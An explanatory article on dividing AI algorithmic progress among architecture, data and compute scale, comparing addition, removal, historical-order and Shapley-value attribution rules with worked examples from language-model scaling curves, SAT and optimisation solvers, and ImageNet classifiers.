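# Attributing algorithmic progress in AI to architecture, data and scale: Shapley values, counterfactuals and the transformer's share

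## What is being measured, and what it means to divide it

Algorithmic progress in artificial intelligence (AI) is the fall over time in the computation needed to train a model to a fixed level of performance. Attributing that progress means dividing it among its sources, such as a new model architecture, better training data or a better training procedure. Some researchers instead divide the whole improvement in AI models, which also owes much to bigger training runs. Most of this work concerns language models, which predict text. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues estimated in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024) that the computation these models require for a given performance halved about every eight months from 2012 to 2023, a reduction of roughly 22,000-fold.

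Most studies use the term "algorithmic progress" loosely, to include better data. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, calls the term a bit of a misnomer because much of the gain may come from data, and uses "software progress" instead.

### Compute, loss and the scaling law

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in FLOPs (floating-point operations). It depends mainly on N, the number of parameters (the values that training adjusts), and D, the number of tokens (the words or pieces of words that the model processes). For each token, training takes about two operations per parameter to compute a prediction and about four more to work out how to correct the parameters. Total compute C is therefore about 6ND. By this formula, Gopher, a DeepMind model with 280 billion parameters and 300 billion training tokens, took about 5 × 10²³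 FLOPs.

Researchers usually measure the resulting model by its loss. At each position in a text, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the loss is the average negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually followed. A lower loss is better. A loss of 2 corresponds to the uncertainty of choosing among about seven equally likely tokens. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) describes this quantity as a raw model's ability to compress the information in text, before the reinforcement learning that teaches it to write code or solve science problems. An attribution based on loss leaves out whatever that training adds.

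No model can bring the loss to zero, because text is partly unpredictable. The part above this floor is the reducible loss. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models and fitted a formula, known as a scaling law, to their losses:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the error that would remain however large the model and however long its training. The second term is the error from the model's limited size, and the third is the error from its limited training. *Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) found that the original fitting procedure had stopped too early. It refitted the formula to 240 points recovered from a published figure and obtained E = 1.82, A = 482, α = 0.348, B = 2,085 and β = 0.366.

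With these constants, doubling the number of parameters removes about 21% of the second term, and doubling the tokens removes about 22% of the third. Even with the best split between parameters and tokens, halving the reducible loss takes roughly fifty times the compute. A drop in loss that looks small can therefore correspond to a very large reduction in the compute needed, which is one reason researchers express improvements as factors of compute.

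### The LSTM, the transformer and the split between size and data

The LSTM (long short-term memory network) was a standard architecture for language models before 2017. It reads text one token at a time and carries forward a memory of fixed size. At each step, "gates" (numbers between 0 and 1) control how much of the old memory to keep and how much new information to add. Everything the network retains about earlier text has to fit into that memory. The steps also have to run in sequence, which makes poor use of hardware built to do many calculations at once.

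Researchers at Google introduced the transformer in 2017. Instead of keeping a running memory, it uses an operation called attention, which computes for each token a weighted combination of information from the tokens before it. A distant word can therefore influence a prediction directly. During training, the transformer can process all positions in a passage at the same time. Nearly all later large language models descend from this design, with many smaller changes to its components.

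The third change was in how developers used a given amount of compute, with the architecture left as it was. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues had advised putting most of a tenfold increase in compute into model size, with 5.5 times the parameters and 1.8 times the tokens. Hoffmann and colleagues found that the two should grow equally, by about 3.2 times each. They traced part of the disagreement to the earlier experiments, which relied mostly on small models and used one fixed training length and learning-rate schedule for every model. The new rule of thumb was about 20 tokens per parameter. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reports that GPT-3 and Gopher had only one or two.

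To test the rule, DeepMind trained Chinchilla on the same compute budget as Gopher, with a quarter of the parameters (70 billion) and more than four times the tokens (1.4 trillion). Chinchilla outperformed Gopher on a wide range of tasks. Under the corrected scaling law, Chinchilla's smaller size adds about 0.03 to its predicted loss, and its longer training subtracts about 0.06. Researchers call the older practice Kaplan scaling and the newer one Chinchilla scaling, and they count the switch as algorithmic progress.

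### Compute-equivalent gain and effective compute

The compute-equivalent gain of a new method is the factor by which training compute would have to increase for an older method, the reference algorithm, to match the new method's performance. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) illustrates the calculation with invented figures. A company trains a model with 10²⁵ FLOPs in 2025 and another with better methods and 3 × 10²⁵ FLOPs in 2026. According to the scaling curve for its 2025 methods, they would have needed 10²⁶ FLOPs to match the 2026 model. The compute-equivalent gain is 10²⁶ divided by 3 × 10²⁵, or about 3.3.

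Effective compute is training compute multiplied by this gain. The 2026 model has an effective compute of 10²⁶ FLOPs relative to the 2025 methods, although the company used less than a third of that in actual training compute.

Under the corrected scaling law, a model with about 47 billion parameters trained on 890 billion tokens would reach Gopher's predicted loss with 2.5 × 10²³ FLOPs, half of what Gopher used. The compute-equivalent gain from better allocation is therefore about 2 for Gopher. Ho and colleagues calculated a gain of 2 to 4 for the largest models of their time, depending on model size.

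### Two questions that are easy to confuse

In Davidson's example, effective compute grew tenfold in a year, from 10²⁵ to 10²⁶. Using more compute contributed a factor of 3, and better algorithms contributed a factor of 3.3. Because these factors multiply, researchers often compare them by their logarithms, which add. A contributor's log share is the logarithm of its gain divided by the logarithm of the total gain. Here the log share is 48% for compute and 52% for algorithms.

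Suppose that a single innovation doubled efficiency within the 3.3-fold algorithmic gain. In log terms, it accounts for 58% of the algorithmic gain and 30% of the whole improvement. Both figures are correct, but a reader who sees one without its denominator can easily mistake it for the other.

One question is what share of all performance gains came from algorithms rather than compute. Ho and colleagues concluded that growth in compute contributed more to the gains in language models between 2012 and 2023. For image classifiers, Erdil and Besiroglu (2022), in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, found the two about equally important. The balance can also depend on the period. In December 2026, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish attributed a large part of the recent rise in AI capability to better algorithms, according to the Taiwanese newspaper 自由時報's *AI變強不必一味堆晶片！Anthropic揭Claude進步關鍵在演算法*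 (2026).

Researchers also ask separately how much of the algorithmic gain came from one innovation, usually the transformer. Ho and colleagues put its share at about a fifth. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) attribute 72% to the move from LSTMs to transformers. Both figures are shares of the algorithmic gain, not of the total improvement in language models, so even if the 72% is right, most of the total improvement could have come from compute.

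Forecasters mainly need the answer to the first question. Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* separates the two sources statistically and estimates that the compute needed for a given capability falls about sixfold each year. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) models the length of task AI agents can complete as a function of training compute and algorithms, to predict what would happen if compute grew more slowly. Davidson divides the rate of algorithmic improvement by the growth in research inputs to judge whether AI systems that do AI research could set off a runaway acceleration.

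The second question matters more to people who allocate research money. If a few architectural changes produced most of the gain, laboratories have reason to look for another such change and less reason to expect much from small refinements. Gundlach and colleagues list such guidance as one purpose of their work.

### Old and new software on old and new machines

Attribution is simplest where the contributors are physically separable, as software and hardware are. *Progress in Mathematical Programming Solvers from 2001 to 2020* (Koch, Berthold and colleagues, 2022) studied software that solves optimisation problems. Solving a linear program means finding the best plan under constraints that are all straight-line relationships. A mixed-integer program also requires some quantities to be whole numbers, which makes it much harder to solve.

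"Progress in mathematical programming solvers from 2001 to 2020" reports that old software ran about 20 times faster on a modern computer than on an 870 MHz Pentium III. On the modern computer, solvers from around 2020 were about 9 times faster than solvers from around 2001 on linear programs and about 50 times faster on mixed-integer programs. Multiplying the hardware and solver speedups gives a total of about 180 times for linear programs and 1,000 times for mixed-integer programs.

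Running time is the number of operations a program needs divided by the number the machine performs per second. A better algorithm reduces the first number, and a better machine raises the second. If the machine speeds up every program by the same factor, the order of the improvements doesn't matter, so each has a single speedup factor, and the total speedup is the product of these factors.

Even here this is an approximation. The hardware factor ranged from about 15 to more than 45 across individual problems. Some hardware improvements, such as parallel cores, give old programs almost no benefit until somebody rewrites them, so that part of the gain requires both new hardware and new software. Koch and colleagues could not check whether the factors multiply for every combination of solver and machine, because current solvers do not run on the old 32-bit machines. (Erdil and Besiroglu mistakenly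 describe the study as having run new solvers on old hardware.) The factor of 50 covers only the 105 of 339 mixed-integer problems that both generations could solve within a day. On the largest recent benchmark set, no old solver could solve 149 of the 240 problems, so no speed-up factor exists for them.

Fichte, Hecher and Szeider (2020), in *A Time Leap Challenge for SAT-Solving*, did manage to run all four combinations. A SAT solver looks for a way to make a logical formula true. They took three solvers from 1996 to 2003 and three from 2016 to 2019, and ran each on a computer from 1999 and on one from 2019. The test set held 200 problems, with a limit of 900 seconds for each. The average numbers solved were:

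| | 1999 computer | 2019 computer |
|---|---|---|
| Old solvers | 53 | 80 |
| New solvers | 94 | 191 |

A contributor's marginal contribution is the change in the result when it joins a given set of others. New hardware adds 27 solved problems with the old solvers and 97 with the new ones. New solvers add 41 on the old computer and 111 on the new one. The separate gains over the old hardware and solvers sum to 68, but making both changes adds 138. The difference of 70 is the interaction, the part of the joint gain that the separate gains do not explain.

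Multiplying does not remove it, because new hardware alone raises the count by a factor of 1.5 and new solvers alone by 1.8, which predicts a 2.7-fold rise, but the actual rise was 3.6-fold. Some of this gap may come from the unit of measurement, since a count of problems solved before a deadline behaves differently from a running time. Fichte and colleagues concluded that algorithms had mattered at least as much as hardware. New solvers on the old machine solved slightly more problems than old solvers on the new machine (94 against 80), and the two combinations tied at 124 when the best results from each group of three solvers were pooled.

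The solver calculation works because the task stays the same and only the time changes, whereas a neural network given more compute reaches a different loss. Erdil and Besiroglu point out that nobody can generally derive in advance how many training steps a model needs to reach a given performance, so researchers have to estimate the gain from experiments or statistical fits. A single multiplier is adequate only if the new method reduces the compute needed by the same factor at every level of compute and whatever other changes accompany it. Some methods save more in larger runs.

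That second condition already fails among the features of a solver. Koch and colleagues declined to say how much each feature had contributed to the speed-up. One simplification step can remove variables and so allow another step to remove more, in which case the two contribute more together than they would separately. In other cases, when one feature is switched off, the remaining features make up for much of the loss.

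The components of a language model can overlap in the same way. In small-scale experiments, Gundlach and colleagues measured the gains from a series of changes that lead from an LSTM to a modern transformer. The individual gains multiplied to 21.7, but the changes together produced a gain of only 7.9. Dividing the 7.9 among the changes requires deciding which individual gains to reduce, by a combined factor of 2.7.

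## Rules for dividing a gain: one at a time, in historical order, or averaged over all orders

Gundlach and colleagues handled the mismatch by shrinking the individual gains in proportion. Four of the changes they studied were refinements that developers made to the transformer after 2017: a newer activation function, a different method of normalising the signals inside the network, rotary positional encodings (a way of representing each token's position in the text) and a different learning-rate schedule. Undoing these one at a time gave gains that multiply to 3.55, but undoing all four together gave a gain of only 1.33. The researchers therefore scaled down the logarithms of the four gains by the same factor, so that the gains multiplied to 1.33. This reduced the gain from rotary encodings from 1.44-fold to about 1.09-fold.

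Four other rules are more standard:

- Addition: each contributor gets the gain from adding it alone to the old system.
- Removal: each contributor gets the loss from taking it alone out of the new system. An experiment of this kind is an ablation.
- Historical order: the contributors join the old system one after another, in the order in which they appeared, and each gets the gain at its own step.
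- The Shapley value: each contributor gets the gain at its own step, averaged over every order in which the contributors could join.

If the contributors do not interact, all four rules give the same answer. With interactions they can differ widely, even for two contributors.

### Four combinations of architecture and compute

Gundlach and colleagues fitted curves to their small training runs in which the reducible loss falls as a power of training compute C. For the LSTM, the reducible loss is 39.7 × C^(−0.067). For the modern transformer, it is 86.2 × C^(−0.093). Suppose that developers begin with an LSTM trained with 10¹⁶ FLOPs and end with a modern transformer trained with 10²². The curves then give four reducible losses:

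| | 10¹⁶ FLOPs | 10²² FLOPs |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 3.36 | 1.33 |
| Modern transformer | 2.80 | 0.78 |

The two contributors are architecture and compute, and the gain to divide is the fall from 3.36 to 0.78.

These numbers are an illustrative calculation. The largest transformer in the experiments had about 29 million parameters and trained on 40 tokens per parameter, or about 2 × 10¹⁷ FLOPs by the 6ND formula. The right-hand column is for about 50,000 times as much compute, so both of its entries are extrapolations.

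If the gain is measured as the fall in loss, architecture's share hardly depends on the order. Switching to the transformer lowers the loss by 0.561 if it comes first, at 10¹⁶ FLOPs, and by 0.558 if it comes last, at 10²² FLOPs. Each is about 22% of the total fall of 2.59. But the two figures agree only by coincidence, because of where the endpoints lie. At 10¹⁹ FLOPs, the gap between the two loss curves is 0.64. If compute had stopped there, architecture's share would have been 30% if it came first and 34% if it came last.

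Researchers usually work with ratios, because on a power-law curve every tenfold increase in compute divides the reducible loss by the same factor. Between the first run and the last, the loss falls by a factor of 4.34. If the switch to the transformer happens at 10¹⁶ FLOPs, it divides the loss by 1.20, which is 12% of the total reduction on a log scale. The extra compute then divides the transformer's loss by 3.61, which is the other 88%. If the switch happens at 10²² FLOPs instead, the extra compute divides the LSTM's loss by 2.52 (63%), and the switch then divides it by 1.72 (37%).

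| Rule, measured in log loss | Architecture | Compute | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 12.4% | 63.1% | 75.5% |
| Removal | 36.9% | 87.6% | 124.5% |
| Architecture first, then compute | 12.4% | 87.6% | 100% |
| Compute first, then architecture | 36.9% | 63.1% | 100% |
| Shapley value | 24.7% | 75.3% | 100% |

Architecture's share varies threefold here, although every row uses the same four losses.

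### Why one-at-a-time shares miss 100%

The addition shares sum to about 76% because the transformer benefits more from extra compute than the LSTM does, and neither addition experiment adds both the transformer and the compute. The removal shares sum to about 124% because each removal experiment removes that extra benefit, so the removal rule counts it twice. With two contributors, the addition and removal sums always average exactly 100%.

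Overlapping contributors produce the opposite pattern. If two filters each remove the same bad documents from a training set, either one alone delivers the whole gain, so the addition shares sum to 200%. Removing one filter while keeping the other changes nothing, so the removal shares sum to zero. A researcher who ran only the ablations would conclude that neither filter was useful.

The four transformer refinements behave more like parts that depend on each other. Gundlach and colleagues measured each refinement's gain by removing it, and in logarithms these gains add up to 444% of the joint gain of 1.33×. They compare this to putting a Model T engine into a modern car. The engine might do far worse there than in a Model T, because the rest of the car is built for a different engine, so the test would exaggerate how much better modern engines are. The size of the excess is uncertain, however.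 The 1.33× comes from curves fitted across many model sizes. Comparing individual training runs, which is closer to how they measured the separate refinements, gave a joint gain of 2.7×. The individual gains add up to 128% of that, again in logarithms.

Addition and removal are still useful experiments. Removal gives a good estimate of what a developer would lose today by going back to an LSTM, and addition shows what an old system would have gained from one new idea. The problem is presenting their results as shares of a whole. This is an old problem in economics. As Hart (1990) explains in *Advances in Value Theory*, paying all participants what the group would lose without them is a long-standing principle, but the payments generally do not add up to what the group has earned.

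Rescaling the shares to sum to 100% would still leave much of the disagreement. Architecture would get 16% from the addition results and 30% from the removal results.

### Following historical order

Gains measured in sequence always sum to the total, because each step begins where the previous one ended. Historical order is also attractive because every step starts from a system that people were using at the time.

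In the example, the result depends on when the transformer arrived relative to the growth in compute. Architecture gets 37% if all the compute growth came first and 12% if the transformer came first. Developers increased their compute both before and after 2017, so a historical account would split that growth into stages. If they switched from LSTMs to transformers when training runs had reached 10¹⁷ FLOPs, architecture's share is 17%. The share rises to 25% for a switch at 10¹⁹ FLOPs and 33% for a switch at 10²¹.

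The technology and the two endpoints are the same in each case, and only the date of the switch differs. A later invention gets more credit because the runs it improves are larger, so someone who invented the transformer early would appear to have contributed less than someone who invented it late. This may be acceptable in a history of what happened at each moment, but it is an odd way to compare the importance of ideas.

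Historical order assigns the whole of an interaction, whether positive or negative, to the contributor that arrives last. This favours the later of two contributors when they reinforce each other. When they overlap, the earlier one gets credit for the shared gain and the later one only for what it adds. The first of the two identical document filters would get 100% of the gain and the second nothing, even if their inventors published a week apart.

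### Averaging over every order

The mathematician Lloyd Shapley introduced his value in 1953, as a way to assess what each player in a cooperative game could expect to receive. Players form coalitions, each coalition can earn a certain amount, and the question is how to divide what they all earn together. In an attribution, the players are the contributors and the earnings are the improvement in the measured result. If v(S) is the improvement when the contributors in a set S are present and the rest are absent, the Shapley value of contributor i is:

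φᵢ = Σ over S of [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

Here n is the number of contributors, |S| is the number in S, and the sum runs over every set S of contributors that excludes i. The first bracket is the fraction of all orders in which exactly the members of S come before i. There are |S|! ways to arrange the contributors before i and (n − |S| − 1)! ways to arrange those after it, out of n! orders. The second bracket is i's marginal contribution to S.

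With two contributors there are two orders, each with a weight of 1/2, so architecture's Shapley value is the average of 12.4% and 36.9%, or 24.7%. With three, each contributor has four marginal contributions. The ones for joining first and last have a weight of 1/3 each, and the two for joining second have a weight of 1/6 each.

The same calculation applies to the SAT-solver experiment of Fichte and colleagues. New hardware adds 27 or 97 solved problems, depending on the order, for an average of 62. New solvers add 41 or 111, for an average of 76, or 55% of the total gain.

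Erdil and Besiroglu used the Shapley value for image classifiers because substituting the newer year, dataset and compute one at a time gave shares that depended on the order of substitution. The Shapley value averages each factor's share over all six possible orders.

The number of combinations doubles with each added contributor. Three contributors require eight values of v, and ten require 1,024. Each value must be measured with a training run or estimated.

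#### The properties that single it out

Many other averages are possible, and the case for this one rests largely on a proof that no other rule has a certain set of properties. Hart lists the standard ones:

- Efficiency: the shares sum to the total gain.
- Symmetry: identical contributors get identical shares. Two contributors count as identical if they add the same amount to every set of the others.
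- Null player: a contributor that never changes the result gets nothing.
- Additivity: if the result is the sum of two results, a contributor's share of the sum is the sum of its shares of the two.

Addition and removal fail efficiency. Following a single historical order meets every requirement except symmetry. Proportional rescaling fails additivity.

Most people would readily accept the first three properties. Additivity looks more like a mathematical convenience, but it is useful when a researcher measures the improvement on news text and on computer code and then adds the two. It ensures that each factor gets the same credit whether the researcher divides the gains before or after adding them.

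Additivity is not needed as a separate assumption. In *Axiomatizing the Shapley Value Without Linearity*, Young (1982) kept efficiency and symmetry and added one condition: if a contributor's marginal contribution to every set of the others stays the same or rises, its share of the gain, measured as an amount (such as a fall in log loss) rather than a percentage, must not fall. Only the Shapley value satisfies all three. Young's proof uses only a weaker form of the added condition, that a contributor's share depends only on its own marginal contributions. Proportional rescaling breaks this weaker condition too, because a larger effect for one contributor changes the scaling factor and therefore the others' shares, even if their own effects are unchanged.

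Sergiu Hart and Andreu Mas-Colell found another way to divide the gain, which in effect repairs the removal rule. They assigned each set of contributors a number, called its potential, so that the drops in potential from removing each member separately add up to the set's gain. Only one assignment does this, apart from an arbitrary constant, and the drops are the Shapley values.

With two contributors, architecture and compute, the gains in base-10 logarithms of the reducible loss are 0.079 for architecture alone, 0.402 for compute alone and 0.637 for both together. The potential of a single contributor equals its gain. The potential P of the pair must satisfy (P − 0.402) + (P − 0.079) = 0.637, so P is 0.559. Removing architecture lowers the potential by 0.157 and removing compute lowers it by 0.480, which are 25% and 75% of the combined gain.

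#### Use in economics

Economists face the same problem when they ask, for example, how much of a rise in inequality came from wages and how much from taxes. Shorrocks (2013), in *Decomposition procedures for distributional analysis*, used the Shapley value to build a general framework for such questions. Audoly, McGee and colleagues (2025), in *A Practitioner’s Note on the Shapley-Owen-Shorrocks Decomposition*, list more recent applications, including differences in wealth by race, the volatility of firms' output and the gap in education between people with and without an early disability. They consider the method underused. Many economic studies still eliminate factors in a single order. Audoly and colleagues praise one of these, by Makoto Nakajima and Irina Telyukova, for also checking its results under other orders.

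Their note also stresses that the method divides a change from some reference point. If the outcome is still 10 when all the factors are absent, no factor gets credit for that 10. In the language-model example, the Shapley values divide the improvement over an LSTM trained with 10¹⁶ FLOPs, so they give no credit to the earlier research that made that LSTM possible.

### The unit can decide the order

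Because the Shapley value is additive, its results stay consistent when measurements are added together or rescaled, but not when they are converted to logarithms. Architecture therefore gets 22% of the fall in loss but 25% of the fall in log loss. The four properties don't determine which unit to use, so a researcher has to choose one before dividing the gain.

Effective compute can be expressed in LSTM-equivalent FLOPs, the compute an LSTM would need to reach a given loss. By the fitted curves, an LSTM would need about 3.2 × 10²⁵ FLOPs to match the transformer trained with 10²², a compute-equivalent gain of about 3,200. Effective compute has therefore risen from 10¹⁶ to 3.2 × 10²⁵, or 9.51 orders of magnitude. Actual compute accounts for 6 of these and the architecture for the other 3.51, so architecture's log share is 37%.

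The architecture's log share falls to 12% when the same progress is measured in transformer-equivalent FLOPs. A modern transformer would have needed only about 1.4 × 10¹⁵ FLOPs to match the original LSTM run, so effective compute has risen from 1.4 × 10¹⁵ to 10²², or 6.85 orders of magnitude. Actual compute again accounts for 6 of these, and the architecture for the other 0.85.

These are the same 37% and 12% that came from adding architecture last and adding it first. In both accounts, a millionfold increase in training compute counts as six orders of magnitude, but the gain credited to it differs. With LSTM-equivalent FLOPs, compute is credited with the gain it would produce in an LSTM. This is its marginal contribution when it is added first, so architecture gets the rest. With transformer-equivalent FLOPs, compute is credited with the gain it produces in a transformer, as if the new architecture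 had already been in place.

Anyone who divides effective compute into "growth in compute" and "better algorithms" has therefore chosen an order, perhaps without noticing. Effective compute is usually measured against the older method, which gives algorithms the larger of the two possible shares when the new method gains more from larger runs. If the compute-equivalent gain were the same at every scale, measuring against either method would give the same shares.

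### Reporting the interaction separately

Instead of dividing the interaction, a researcher can leave it as a separate item. Game theorists have a systematic way to do this, using quantities known as Harsanyi dividends after the economist John Harsanyi. The dividend of a set of contributors is the part of their joint gain that no smaller set among them explains. For a single contributor it is simply the gain from adding it alone, and for a pair it is the interaction. For three contributors A, B and C it is:

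v(ABC) − v(AB) − v(AC) − v(BC) + v(A) + v(B) + v(C)

In the example, architecture alone accounts for 12.4% of the fall in log loss, compute alone for 63.1%, and the pair for the remaining 24.5%. The exponents of the two curves differ by 0.026 and compute grows by six orders of magnitude, so the pair's dividend is 0.026 × 6 = 0.156 out of a total of 0.637. It would be zero if the curves had the same exponent, and it would keep growing if compute increased further.

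Young's paper writes the Shapley value as an equal division of each set's dividend among its members. Architecture gets its own 12.4% plus half of 24.5%, which again makes 24.7% after rounding. Audoly and colleagues show the same equal division with an equation in which one term is the product of two factors. Each factor gets half of that term, whatever the factors' sizes.

The equal split follows from symmetry, not from any measurement. The interaction exists only when the transformer and the larger run are both present, so no experiment could show that one of them deserves more of it. Some researchers use weighted Shapley values, which divide the dividends unequally, but they have to choose the weights on other grounds.

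Reporting the dividends separately makes this visible but lengthens the table. Five contributors have 31 dividends, some of which may be negative because the contributors overlap. With two or three contributors, the full list is short enough to print, and readers can then apply a different rule without repeating the work.

### How many contributors are there?

Suppose a gain appears only when the transformer and four refinements are all present. If the refinements count as one contributor, they get 1/2 of the credit and the transformer gets the other 1/2. If a researcher lists the refinements separately, there are five contributors and each gets 1/5. Listing them separately therefore raises the refinements' combined share from 1/2 to 4/5 and cuts the transformer's to 1/5.

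Real gains are usually less extreme. Splitting a bundle changes the transformer's share only through interactions that involve more than one of the bundled parts. If the transformer interacts only with the activation function, it gets half of that interaction however many other refinements are on the list. The problem is more serious where many components depend on each other, and the gap between 3.55 and 1.33 suggests that some of the transformer's refinements do.

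The mathematician Guillermo Owen proposed a version of the Shapley value for players who belong to groups. The Owen value averages only over orders in which the members of each group join consecutively. In effect, it divides the gain among the groups, then divides each group's share among its members. If the four refinements form one group and the transformer is on its own, the transformer again gets 1/2 and each refinement gets 1/8. Audoly and colleagues recommend grouping factors that naturally move together, such as all the prices in an economy. Grouping also reduces the number of combinations to calculate.

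This determines how to calculate the shares but not how to choose the groups. A researcher could just as reasonably put the transformer and the activation function into a group called "architecture" and the other three refinements into a second group. Each group would get 1/2, and the transformer's share would drop to 1/4. So a researcher who includes "the transformer" and "other improvements" among the headings of an attribution needs to state exactly what each heading covers and whether they fixed the list before seeing the results.

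### Orders that could not have happened

Averaging over every order includes some implausible histories. In one of the two orders of architecture and compute, developers scale an LSTM to 10²² FLOPs before switching to the transformer, and in the other they have the modern transformer while training runs are still at 10¹⁶ FLOPs. With more contributors, some orders can be impossible. For example, rotary encodings in the form that transformers use act on the attention operation, so they cannot come before attention.

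Frye, Rowat and Feige (2019), in *Asymmetric Shapley values*, raise this kind of objection when using Shapley values to explain a machine-learning model's predictions, with facts about a person as the players. The standard calculation mixes facts from different people, so it can create a person who is listed as both never married and a husband. The model's output for such a person means very little, yet it affects the shares. Frye and colleagues therefore fill in the missing facts only with values compatible with the known ones.

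They also object that the ordinary Shapley value ignores what causes what. Their asymmetric Shapley values give weight only to selected orders, such as those in which causes come before their effects. These values still satisfy efficiency, the null-player property and additivity, and lose only symmetry. Researchers can use whatever causal knowledge they have. If they know only that one factor comes first, they put it first and average over the orders of the rest.

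Restricting the orders can change the ranking substantially. Frye and colleagues trained a neural network to predict from census data whether a person earned more than $50,000. They required age, sex, native country and race to come before the eight other features, which leaves one in 495 of the possible orders. Sex had a fairly small Shapley value under the ordinary rule but the largest of any feature under the restricted one. Sex predicts marital status, occupation and working hours, so when it comes first it gets the credit for the information it shares with them.

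Game theorists have studied such restrictions since at least the early 1990s. *Hodge decomposition and the Shapley value of a cooperative game* (2017) gives a small example in which one player has a left glove, two others each have a right glove, and only a matching pair has any value. Averaged over all six orders, the left glove's owner gets 2/3 of the pair's value. If one of the right-glove owners is not allowed to come first, four orders remain and the left glove's owner gets 1/2.

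Restricting the orders can deny credit to an invention that others depend on, even though the restriction seems natural for technology, where some inventions plainly depend on others. For the gain that requires the transformer and all four refinements, suppose only orders in which the transformer comes first are allowed. The transformer adds nothing on its own, and whichever refinement arrives last gets the whole gain. Averaged over the 24 remaining orders, each refinement gets 1/4 of the gain and the transformer gets zero.

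A general version of the rule, which Ulrich Faigle and Walter Kern published in 1992, has the same effect. *Information Decomposition based on Cooperative Game Theory* (2019) describes it as replacing symmetry with "hierarchical strength", so that contributors share a joint gain according to their position in the permitted orders. A contributor gains strength by arriving after the others that the joint gain requires, which a prerequisite can never do. Coming first was an advantage in the census experiment because the features overlapped, but it is a disadvantage for contributors that reinforce each other. Limiting the average to feasible histories can therefore reduce the credit given to the inventions that made later ones possible.

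Changing the order also does not capture everything the transformer may have caused. Its better use of parallel hardware may have encouraged laboratories to pay for larger training runs. Adding the transformer first in the four-cell example holds compute at 10¹⁶ FLOPs, so it leaves out this effect. To credit the transformer with the extra spending, a researcher would have to estimate how much smaller the later runs would have been without it and include that difference in its contribution. Frye and colleagues do something similar when they let a feature's effects vary with the feature.

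The objection about impossible histories also confuses impossible orders with meaningless combinations. The Shapley formula uses orders only to decide how much weight each combination gets, so the evidence depends on whether the combinations make sense. Nobody could have trained a modern transformer in 2012, but anybody can now train one with the compute of 2012 and measure its loss. An LSTM with rotary encodings is a more serious problem, because it is unclear what system the phrase describes. Any value a researcher assigns to it is made up, so it would be better to merge the two contributors or exclude the orders that need this combination.

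When all the combinations are meaningful, averaging is a reasonable way to summarise a gain that nobody has grounds to assign to one contributor. It is less suitable for decisions, because laboratories in different situations need different figures. A laboratory that wants to know what it would lose by giving up transformers at its present scale needs the removal figure, and one that trains only small models needs the gap between the curves at small scale. The average of the two figures doesn't fit either case. With only two contributors, "between 12% and 37%, depending on the order" is also more informative than "25%", because the range shows how much the choice of rule matters.

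The LSTM trained with 10²² FLOPs is also a meaningful combination, but it is hard to measure fairly. Gundlach and colleagues point out that researchers needed years to learn how to scale transformers well, and that a comparable search for the best LSTM settings becomes computationally infeasible for much larger models. The LSTM's loss of 1.33 is therefore an estimate, and both the 37% and the Shapley value of 25% depend on it.

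## Estimating contributions from records of past models

Most rules for dividing a gain need results from combinations that nobody trained, such as the methods of 2012 with the compute of 2022. Researchers can estimate these missing results by collecting published results for many past models and fitting an equation that predicts performance from a model's date, compute and data. This needs no new training runs, and it can cover models that are too large for most researchers to train. But algorithms usually improved as training runs grew, so their effects are hard to separate.

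### Image classifiers from 2012 to 2022

Erdil and Besiroglu applied this method to ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs that researchers have long used to compare image classifiers. They extended an existing dataset of 124 models and took at most three from any one paper. They left out later re-implementations of old models, which can accidentally benefit from newer software libraries.

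Their fitted equation, without its noise term, is:

P = σ(C) × σ(D)

C = 0.889 + 0.159 × (year − 2012) + 0.154 × ln(compute)

D = 1.783 + 0.019 × (year − 2012) + 0.063 × ln(data)

P is the share of photographs that the model labels correctly. C is effective compute and D is effective data, both on a logarithmic scale. The function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. Compute and data are measured as multiples of the amounts used to train AlexNet, a 2012 network that took 4.7 × 10¹⁷ FLOPs and 1.28 million images. Because the two terms are multiplied, a shortage of either data or compute limits accuracy, however much of the other a model gets.

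The equation has no term for a model's design, so the year serves as a proxy for the quality of its algorithms. One year adds about as much to C as a 2.8-fold increase in compute. Erdil and Besiroglu refitted the equation to random resamples of the data. Their own central estimate is that better algorithms halved the compute needed every nine months, with a wide 95% range of 4 to 25 months.

The fit can separate the effect of the year from that of compute only because some models used unusual amounts of compute for their time. Models from different years with equal compute give evidence about algorithms, and models from the same year with unequal compute give evidence about scale. In *Revisiting algorithmic progress*, an online discussion of the study, the research team said that more models with unusual compute or data would help considerably. They added that the record is probably biased,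 because developers have little reason to make modern methods work well on small budgets, and that compute and data may therefore look more limiting than they are.

#### Filling in the missing combinations

Suppose that a model from 2016 used the same images as AlexNet and 20 times the compute. The equation predicts the accuracy of all four combinations:

| | AlexNet's compute | 20 times as much |
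|---|---|---|
| Methods of 2012 | 60.7% | 68.0% |
| Methods of 2016 | 71.1% | 76.1% |

The total gain is 15.4 percentage points. Four years of better algorithms add 10.4 points if they come first and 8.1 if they come last, an average of about 9.2. The extra compute adds 7.3 points if it comes first and 5.0 if it comes last, an average of about 6.2. The Shapley shares are therefore 60% for algorithms and 40% for compute. The gains from each change alone add up to more than the joint gain because accuracy rises more slowly as it approaches its ceiling.

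When the amount of data also changes, there are eight combinations and six orders to average over. These are three of Erdil and Besiroglu's eleven comparisons, with the shares of the gain in accuracy first and a second set, calculated in log-odds, after the stroke:

| | Algorithms | Compute | Data |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet to ResNet50 | 64.9% / 65.0% | 35.1% / 35.1% | no change |
| AlexNet to ViT-e | 41.6% / 40.2% | 43.6% / 42.6% | 14.8% / 17.2% |
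| ResNeXt-101 to BiT-L | 24.9% / 24.0% | 49.8% / 49.8% | 25.4% / 26.2% |

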